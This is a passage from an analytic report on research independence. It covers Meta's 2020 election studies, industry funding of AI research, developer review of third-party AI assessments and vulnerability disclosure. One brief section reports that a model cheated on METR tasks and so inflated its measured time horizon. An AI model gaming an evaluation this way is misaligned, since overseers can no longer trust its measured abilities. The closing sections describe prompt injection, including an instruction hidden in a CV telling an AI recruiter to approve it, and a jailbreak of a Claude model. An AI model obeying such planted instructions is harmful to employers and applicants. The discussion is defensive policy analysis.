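| Show fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Their share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected |
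| Pay people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks | People who left Facebook knew less about recent news | None detected |

The samples were large. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment on like-minded sources had 23,377 participants and ran for three months from September 24. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of their eight main measures of attitudes, a small amount compared with how much people differ from one another. The deactivation experiment recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter received $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving either platform reduced people's dislike of the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

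Participants were volunteers. Of the 14.6 million Facebook users invited to the study of reshares, 1.3% agreed to take part. The team weighted its results to make them more representative, but weighting can't correct for every way volunteers differ from other users.

The experiments also couldn't show what years of using Facebook had already done to people. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they pointed out that an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good.

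A fourth paper in the 2023 batch was less favorable to Meta. It found that conservatives and liberals on Facebook saw very different political news, and that both Meta's algorithm and users' own choices contributed to the separation.

### "Independence by permission"

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. In a commentary in *Science*, which published three of the four papers, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later projects. He gave his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

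Meta limited the questions the academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features for Facebook and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta allowed only simpler changes, such as a chronological feed or deactivation. The experiments could therefore show that these changes didn't help, but not whether a better design would. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation, which excluded its safeguards, had a similar effect.

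Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they expected these to show the smallest effects of anything in the project. The academics agreed. There were ordinary reasons for this order, since experiments are easier to analyze and leading journals like them. But the first headlines were about Facebook's apparent innocence, and a broader study of what information circulated on Facebook came later. Wagner said that the evidence was consistent with both a public relations strategy and a sensible work schedule.

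The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. It turned out that another paper in the same project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other, but he found Meta's researchers eager to help with methods.

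Several of the academics defended the project. They and Wagner said Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research, according to CJR. This is compatible with Wagner's criticism because he was partly concerned about data that nobody had known to request. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported that participants also warned against copying the arrangement.

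The academics' funding choices would be hard to copy. They took no money from Meta and used their own institutions' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner noted that researchers in many countries could not afford to do this.

### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, published in *Science* in September 2024. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 election. These temporary changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures, were meant to make posts from untrustworthy news sources less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Many took effect during the experiments, so they changed the feed that the control group saw.

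This matters most for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study of chronological feeds. It found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which made Meta's algorithm appear to protect people from misinformation. The paper didn't mention the emergency measures. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm always protects people, when some of the protection may have come from changes that Meta later reversed.

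Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate the size of the problem. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower from Election Day, November 3, until early March 2021 than in the months before and after.

As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency measures caused the 24% drop, which covers only the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, the normal algorithm would have shown about 68 untrustworthy posts, a gap of 32%. If the drop had lasted the whole experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, a gap of 22%. Either way, the algorithm would still show less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the advantage would be smaller than the paper reported.

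These figures are based on the assumption that the measures did not affect the chronological feed and that nothing else changed after the election. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that untrustworthy content was measured differently in their data than in the original study, and that a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

The finding on polarization is harder to adjust. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was deliberately adjusting to make the feed calmer. If Facebook's normal algorithm is more divisive, replacing it might have made a difference that this experiment couldn't detect. The deactivation experiment is less affected because it ended the day after the election, although some emergency measures were already in force by then.

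The *Science* editorial "Context matters in social media" said Meta's emergency efforts might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that the results might have been different under another ranking system, and co-author Neil Malhotra has said that the research applies only to the algorithms of fall 2020. That is a fair limit on the findings, but readers couldn't tell from a general caution that algorithms vary that this one had changed during the experiment.

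Preregistration bound the academics to a plan, but it couldn't have prevented the problem because, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows researchers are studying it could therefore improve its behavior until they finish. There is no sign that Meta did this in 2020, when the election gave it another reason to make changes.

### The project's own evidence

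The strongest evidence that Facebook was behaving unusually came from the project itself. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion posts that Americans had reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts reshared at least 100 times, the number that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between July 1 and December 1, while the total number fell by about 30%. Views of widely shared misinformation dropped almost to zero in the two weeks before the election.

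The decline had begun in the summer, before the first period of intense emergency measures, which González-Bailón and colleagues date from October 9. They suspected that Meta had made other important changes without documenting them. The paper's co-authors included Meta employees. The academics among them asked Meta for more details but did not receive them, so the group had to reconstruct the timeline from public sources, including leaks and investigative journalism.

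Their paper also shows how much depended on Meta's definitions. The project often measured "untrustworthy sources", meaning pages, groups and websites that Meta's outside fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. This definition left out ordinary users, who had started 89% of the roughly 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Only about 16,000 of those posts also counted as coming from an untrustworthy source. A reader who took "untrustworthy content" to mean all misinformation would have greatly underestimated the amount.

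In 2025, researchers debated this dependence in the journal PNAS. Nicole Krause and two colleagues had written that such studies granted companies "control over the coding of variables". González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly disagreed but shared the concern that companies have too much power over data access. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

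Both sides have a point. The academics chose which categories to use and could explain their limits, as the 2024 paper did. But Meta's software sorted users into liberals and conservatives, and Meta's fact-checking program determined which sources counted as untrustworthy. Other researchers couldn't repeat that sorting from scratch.

### How Meta presented the results

Meta couldn't change the papers, but it was free to describe them. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*). Affective polarization is hostility toward people in the other party. Clegg also wrote that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political attitudes, beliefs or behavior.

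Stroud replied that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. *Science* objected too, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The word "alone" also made Clegg's claim easy to defend. Wagner said nobody serious about the subject had argued that social media was the only cause of polarization.

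Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected vigorously. The academics also refused to meet Meta's public relations staff, to keep the company out of how they described their work. This kept the two accounts separate, but Meta still had a larger audience than the academics.

Meta's announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". It quoted Wagner's commentary on the lack of effects, but Times Higher Education reported that the same commentary concludes that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

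*Science* put the papers on its cover under the headline "Wired to Split", which suggested that social media does divide people. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta and outside researchers had asked for a question mark, but *Science* considered its presentation fair. The request was reasonable, since three of the four papers had looked for effects on polarization and found none. The cover and Clegg's statement would have given readers opposite impressions of the research.

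### The papers of 2025 and 2026

The team has continued to publish. A 2025 paper found that deactivating Facebook before the election slightly improved people's emotional state, by 0.06 standard deviations. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political ads from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effects.

Some of the later results are unflattering to Meta. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of accounts that coordinated with one another and hid who they were. These networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15% of Facebook's active users in the country. Meta had no power to stop this paper, and several of its employees co-wrote it. But the paper appeared in April 2026, more than five years after the election, while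 the experiments that Meta wanted to finish first had come out in 2023.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reported an experiment with nearly 16,000 users. For three months, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from half of these users' feeds. Exposure to such sources in those feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed measurably on either platform.

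Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), said in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the paper was good science but that companies might use it to argue that moderation is pointless. The emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in the control group's feed, and the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The paper reported that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 23% of users received nearly 80% of such content. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so nobody could run the same experiment there now.

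Research independent of Meta gives some support to the main results. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined surveys with tracking of people's online activity in two studies, one of the 2020 election and one of the COVID-19 pandemic. People did not become significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube more. This doesn't test polarization, but it makes it less likely that Meta's involvement explains why the 2020 collaboration found so little effect on beliefs.

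All of these studies could miss a slower effect. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and so gradually change what they post. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users can't measure this, because both groups still choose from posts that everyone else has written for the usual algorithm.

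### Which safeguards held

The protections for the papers' text worked. Wagner observed the project for three years and found that the academics controlled the analysis and the wording. When Meta's researchers disagreed with them about methods, the academics decided. Meta let unflattering papers appear and delayed its own announcement when the academics objected. On this evidence, Meta's role didn't make the published results false, but it did limit what they could show.

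The agreement did much less to protect the academics from what they didn't know. Their control over every word of a paper was of limited use if they didn't know that their control group had changed. They had no right to a list of the available data, and Meta had no duty to tell readers when it changed the platform during an experiment. When the academics did learn of the emergency measures and asked for details, Meta could decline to provide them.

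## Does technology companies' funding shape academic research on AI?

The academics who ran the 2020 election studies took no pay from Meta, so the company's influence came through its data and staff. Many academics who study AI do accept money from technology companies. Even without the right to read what a researcher writes, a company that makes a grant can influence which questions researchers study and perhaps what they conclude. There is good evidence on how common these ties are, some on whether they affect the choice of topics, and very little on whether they affect conclusions.

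### Why academics need companies

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) traces how companies came to dominate the field. Among computer science PhD graduates specializing in AI, 21% went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, according to a summary posted by UAEH, a Mexican university. Today in the Markets reported that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, their models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

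Those counts end in 2021. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* also describes young AI researchers moving to large, established companies and warns of a shift from open science toward patents.

Ahmed said many of the researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete. Companies can therefore narrow what universities study without funding or forbidding anything. An academic who still wants to work on the largest models usually needs a company's help.

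### The Grey Hoodie Project

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They used published CVs and websites to look for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known |
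|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–20 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Faculty who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI researchers in general, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists for funding.

The percentages leave out everyone whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine. Among the ethics authors, the true share with company funding could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 unknowns had any, to 71%, if all did. The method probably also pushed the percentages up, because a single award on a sparse web page was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a fuller CV.

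When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had a tie to a technology company. That count gives a student internship the same weight as a large current grant.

They also found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, had an organizer who was then or had recently been affiliated with a technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

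Abdalla and Abdalla's "The Grey Hoodie Project" argues that technology companies' funding can serve the same ends as tobacco money, including a better public image and influence over research questions. Its name refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. The industry's Council for Tobacco Research spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. It would fund basic cancer research if the project didn't mention smoking. Much of this was good science, and it was still useful to the industry. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

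Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their comparison of technology companies to tobacco companies is imperfect. Lawsuits uncovered files showing what tobacco companies intended, but nobody has similar files from technology companies, so they don't claim that those companies mean to distort research. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes a gut reaction that might make academics more critical of their own funding. That reaction may help persuade academics, but it isn't evidence about technology companies.

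### Undisclosed ties in social media research

For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched a database of publications and companies' lists of grants for any author who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written a paper with their employees. They counted ties that fell within each journal's period for declaring interests, which ranged from three to five years.

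They found ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader of the articles could have identified only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

This definition is broad enough to count an article about Twitter if one of its authors recently wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft. Such collaborations were the most common kind of tie, and some authors may not have thought of them as competing interests. But authors also left out funding and employment, since the mix of the three kinds of tie was similar whether or not the article disclosed one.

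Bak-Coleman and colleagues also checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors and found that their search of public sources had caught only 14% of the years in which those editors had company funding. The total could therefore be well above 49%, though many of the missing grants may have gone to people already known to have company ties. Outsiders can't check the count because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

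Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the articles disclosed this. Of the few peer reviewers whose names were public, 30% had ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers were similar, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. They describe the other 20% as independent of industry influence. That description counts every tie as influence, though a reviewer who once had a Google grant may have treated the paper as anyone else would.

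Most authors had no company ties. The top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Companies may have helped these researchers become prominent, as in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, or may have sought out people who were already prominent.

Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage and policy documents. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) cites a similar result for AI research, where papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations. This may be because companies' data and computing power make those papers more useful, but the public still hears more about research with industry ties.

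### Do the topics differ?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tested how people respond to false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads.

This fits the worry that companies prefer research on users' choices to research on their products. But articles on mental health, an uncomfortable subject for Meta, had industry ties at about the average rate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had changed anyone's research plans or funded people who already wanted to study misinformation.

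The 2020 election project provides more direct evidence, because Meta refused to let the academics test new features they had designed. But that was a condition of access, and a researcher with a grant and public data would not have needed Meta's permission.

Neither Bak-Coleman and colleagues nor Abdalla and Abdalla tested whether articles with industry ties reached different conclusions from other articles on the same question. Their studies therefore did not measure the kind of sponsorship bias that researchers have found in medicine.

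### What Google changed in its researchers' papers

Companies have the most control over researchers they employ. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report published in Insurance Journal, described a review that Google introduced that June. Staff had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. Google already checked papers for trade secrets, so the new review served another purpose. According to an internal page, seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

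Reuters found three papers that changed after company reviewers or managers intervened.

| Subject | Draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, and mentioned YouTube | Wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and mentioned no Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Softened the reference, but mentioned fixing inaccurate translations |
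| Models that repeat private or copyrighted text | Described how this could break copyright or European privacy law | Kept the finding and left out the legal risks |

Google left the result in the paper on private and copyrighted text but removed what it might mean for the company. The change to the paper on recommendation systems was more serious because it would have given readers a much better impression of the technology. The published version also didn't credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't determine, so readers had less reason to suspect Google's influence.

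A senior manager had told the researchers on that paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the phrase as though it were Google's instruction to its scientists in general, but Insurance Journal attributes it to one manager discussing one study. Abdalla and Abdalla also suggest that grants to universities may go through similar public relations checks. This is possible, but the Reuters report doesn't show it.

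The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper became public in December 2020. Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on the harms of AI that mimics language, including how it could disadvantage marginalized groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. It is unclear whether the paper went through Google's sensitive topics review.

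A peer reviewer could fairly have made Dean's criticism, but would have left the decision to a journal or conference. Google could decide for itself. Dean also said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company was not blocking the subject as a whole.

### Economic research at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and moved to METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about publishing negative findings,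 such as data on jobs that AI might replace.

In spring 2026 The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who had joined OpenAI two years earlier, had stopped or sidelined several studies. Saunders lists their subjects in *AI Politics 13*: AI's effects on the environment, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and rural areas, ChatGPT's effect on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told the newspaper, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

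His answer is reasonable for long-run forecasts, which are very uncertain because the technology is so new. It is less convincing for a study of who uses ChatGPT or how much electricity and water it needs, because those are practical questions and OpenAI has the data. But nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found, or how many had produced results. Withholding a finished study is closer to what drug companies did with failed trials, while stopping one early may reflect a choice of priorities.

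Saunders contrasts this with Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them. Saunders also points out that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad news, so its openness may be good for business too.

### The Munich institute

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The announcement, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019), called it an independent research center. When a member of the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag) asked what the contract said, the state's science ministry replied that it didn't have the exact text.

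An investigation by the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung later found that Facebook could withhold the money from one year to the next over the institute's choice of personnel, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*. The university also needed Facebook's written approval to replace the founding director, Christoph Lütge. Facebook had publicly said that the money came with no strings attached.

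These terms concern people and money, so Facebook could influence the institute without reading its papers. A director who needs the funder's continued approval and next year's money has a reason to avoid conflict. An assessor who hopes to test a developer's next model has a similar reason. This incentive doesn't prove that anyone at the institute softened a finding.

Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation by paying for research, and said Facebook had made clear that it accepted government oversight. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, agreed that industry funding of ethics research was legitimate, but said it shouldn't relieve companies of their own responsibilities.

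The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin has rules that would exclude the Munich terms. Under its *Fundraising Governance* (2025), funders have no influence over research or personnel, and the institute publishes all its results in whatever form it chooses. Every funding agreement includes these rules. But the institute still needs outside money. By 2021 Google had given it almost €14 million and accounted for a third of its outside funding, according to a New Statesman investigation reposted on The Mail Archive.

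### Can ties exist without influence?

Researchers at institutions funded by technology companies told the New Statesman that they felt no outward pressure to be less critical of their funders, though one described a subtle influence. Google has said that the researchers it supports often publish work it disagrees with, and that it funds specific projects without trying to shape academics' later work (quoted in New Statesman, 2019). The researchers and Google could both be right even if funding has an effect, because a company can choose people whose views already suit it, and researchers may not notice their own caution.

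Google has itself treated funding as a reason for suspicion. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, it questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit critic, because the group received money from Oracle, a Google competitor. The same reasoning would justify closer scrutiny of research that Google funds.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues declare ties of their own. One of them was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. He and a co-author belong to a research center that has accepted funding and computing credits from Microsoft. These ties show how hard it is to work in the field without any, and why a tie alone is weak evidence about a researcher's conclusions. They don't undermine the group's count.

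A better test would take one disputed question, such as whether recommendation algorithms increase polarization, and compare the answers of researchers with and without company ties. It would have to account for access, because researchers working with a company can run experiments that others can't. Company employees co-wrote 8% of the articles that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, and some of that work would probably not exist without the companies' cooperation. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They want the law to require companies to give unaffiliated academics that access.

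## When is a developer's review of outside research justified?

Google's review of sensitive topics helped protect the company's reputation, but METR accepts that a company can also have good reasons to read research before the public does. However, a developer can use the same right of review to protect a secret or to hide something embarrassing.

Industry guidance gives little help in deciding when a developer's review is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends confidentiality agreements and protection for training data and model weights. It leaves rules for sharing findings to future work and doesn't address who decides what an assessor may publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors report what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much computing they used and how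 they checked for misleading results. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which OpenAI doesn't define.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an AAIMES Network paper from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators share information by default and withhold only dangerous test material, methods of attack, and test questions that developers might train on. It does not list trade secrets as an exception, but it is mainly about test design, not companies' internal information.

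### What the usual reasons require

Trade secrets were the companies' main concern in their 2026 negotiations with assessors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published that year. A rival that learned how a company trains its models could copy years of work, and a company that expected such leaks would stop letting assessors in. A company can prevent these leaks by removing specific facts, without changing the assessor's conclusions or tone. But companies can define confidential information much more broadly. One contract excerpt from OpenAI covers anything an assessor learns about the company's business, finances, products, customers or suppliers. That definition would cover the fact that a team had skipped a safety test, which would be of little use to a rival.

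Privacy matters when assessors read real chatbot conversations, because these can reveal a person's illness or debts even without a name. Assessors can remove identifying details or publish only totals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, for example, published counts of researchers' company ties but withheld the underlying data. Privacy would be a weak reason for a developer to hide how many conversations had encouraged self-harm. If a very small number might identify someone, the assessor could write "fewer than ten" instead.

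Developers can also catch factual errors. A model may score badly because the software around it doesn't preserve important information during a long task, or score well because it cheated. In a case OpenAI cites, METR first measured GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after excluding successes that involved cheating. The developer only needs a chance to point out an error, and the assessor can decide what to do about it. As OpenAI warns, a test can also overstate a danger by giving the attacker too large a budget, but a developer might object to a large budget and not to a small one that makes its model look safe.

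Legal duties can justify a short delay in publication. Securities rules commonly restrict a listed company from giving important news to some investors before others. If an assessor found that a major product was unsafe, the company might ask the assessor to wait until everyone could learn this at once. But almost any bad finding about an important product could affect the share price, so a developer could use this reason to delay most criticism. The developer should have to name the rule and say how long a delay it requires.

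Some information, such as a test question that explains how to make a weapon, could help someone cause mass harm. The AAIMES Network suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked such a test, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators could give developers and trusted government bodies more detail than they give the public. The public version would omit the dangerous details, possibly permanently, but still report the result.

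A developer can apply even this reason too broadly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models so they can find software flaws. Anthropic at first required them to keep their findings inside the program, according to Quartz (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes lawmakers' concern that such limits could hinder other defenders. In May 2026 Anthropic let participants share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, if they followed responsible disclosure standards. The original rule was stricter than safety required, though it may not have been meant to hide anything embarrassing.

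### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Developers may also want time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately and publish it later, but they disagree about who should set the publication date.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws in their software could be published. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because nobody would publish a flaw until its fix was ready. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains the fixed deadline it adopted instead. A vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the fix and then publishes the details. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a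 fix is about to arrive.

Under this system, a vendor that delays risks having an unfixed flaw made public. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, and Google acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over reports without deadlines, so the overall gain in security may be smaller than they suggest. But this prioritization is good evidence that deadlines change what vendors do.

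Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Google thinks the risk is small because attackers usually need to combine several flaws, and a fix tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. It has made a few exceptions to its deadlines and lists them publicly. For example, it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw if the vendor denies that it is real or refuses to fix it, so a vendor can't dismiss a finding and also keep it secret. The same rule would suit AI, since a developer that calls a weakness trivial has no good reason to delay a report about it.

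Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would also publish the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows, for example, that the team reported flaws to Apple on October 30, 2026, and that the deadline is January 28, 2027. The public learns that a reported flaw is pending but not how to exploit it.

AI is shortening these periods. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that people who find a flaw can no longer assume they are the only ones who know about it. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will replace the company's 90-day deadline with targets of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others.

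That policy covers flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. For flaws in its own infrastructure and code, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and its rules set no deadline for giving it. OpenAI agrees on a disclosure date only after it has a fix or has sufficiently reduced the risk. Both companies therefore control when flaws in their own systems are disclosed, a control that Google's researchers stopped giving to vendors. But OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets OpenAI publish flaws in other companies' software without those companies' consent, for instance if they are unlikely to act.

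### Weaknesses that a developer can't fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully prevent some attacks on AI models. One example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling an AI recruiter to approve it. Databases used to have a similar problem, which programmers can solve by separating instructions from data. A language model doesn't distinguish between the two, because it predicts each next word from all the text before it.

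Developers can block particular attacks quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within weeks the company had trained a filter that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks.

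If an assessor agrees to wait for a fix that never comes, the developer effectively has a veto. It would be better to keep the deadline but limit what the assessor publishes when it passes. The assessor could describe the weakness and how serious it is, but leave out instructions for exploiting it that would still work. David C advises organizations to design their systems around prompt injection, or not to use AI where they can't accept the remaining risk, and they need to know about the weakness to do either.

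The same attack may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that companies don't normally pass on the reports they receive, so the person who discovers a flaw has to notify each affected company. If an agreement let an assessor tell only the developer it was working with, users of the other companies' models would remain exposed.

### A test for developers' requests

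These cases suggest six questions to ask when a developer wants to change or delay a report:

1. Is the reason on a list that both sides agreed on before the work began?
2. Would the developer ask for the same change if the finding were flattering?
3. Does the restriction have an end date?
4. Has the developer explained its reasons?
5. Can someone other than the developer settle a disagreement?
6. Will readers know that something is missing or delayed?

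A developer's request to remove material can be reasonable without meeting every condition. For example, instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret indefinitely, so a request to remove them doesn't need an end date. An especially useful question is whether the developer would have requested the same removal if the finding had been flattering, because a trade secret is as useful to a rival in a favorable report as in a critical one. An assessor can't be sure of the answer, but it can check what the developer removed from earlier, more favorable reports.

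Suppose an assessor sends a developer a draft and receives four requests. The first is to delete a description of the mix of data used to train the model. Training data is on the agreed list, and the developer also removed such details from a favorable report last year. The assessor should agree, mark the deletion, and set a date to reconsider it, since the information will lose value as newer models replace this one. If they disagree about whether the detail is secret, an outside expert could read the passage and decide.

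The developer also wants to delay the description of a jailbreak "until we have a fix". This is a good reason to delay, but the developer has set no time limit. The assessor could offer to wait 45 days and announce immediately that it has reported a jailbreak. After the 45 days, it would publish the finding, leaving out the exact method if it still worked and was dangerous.

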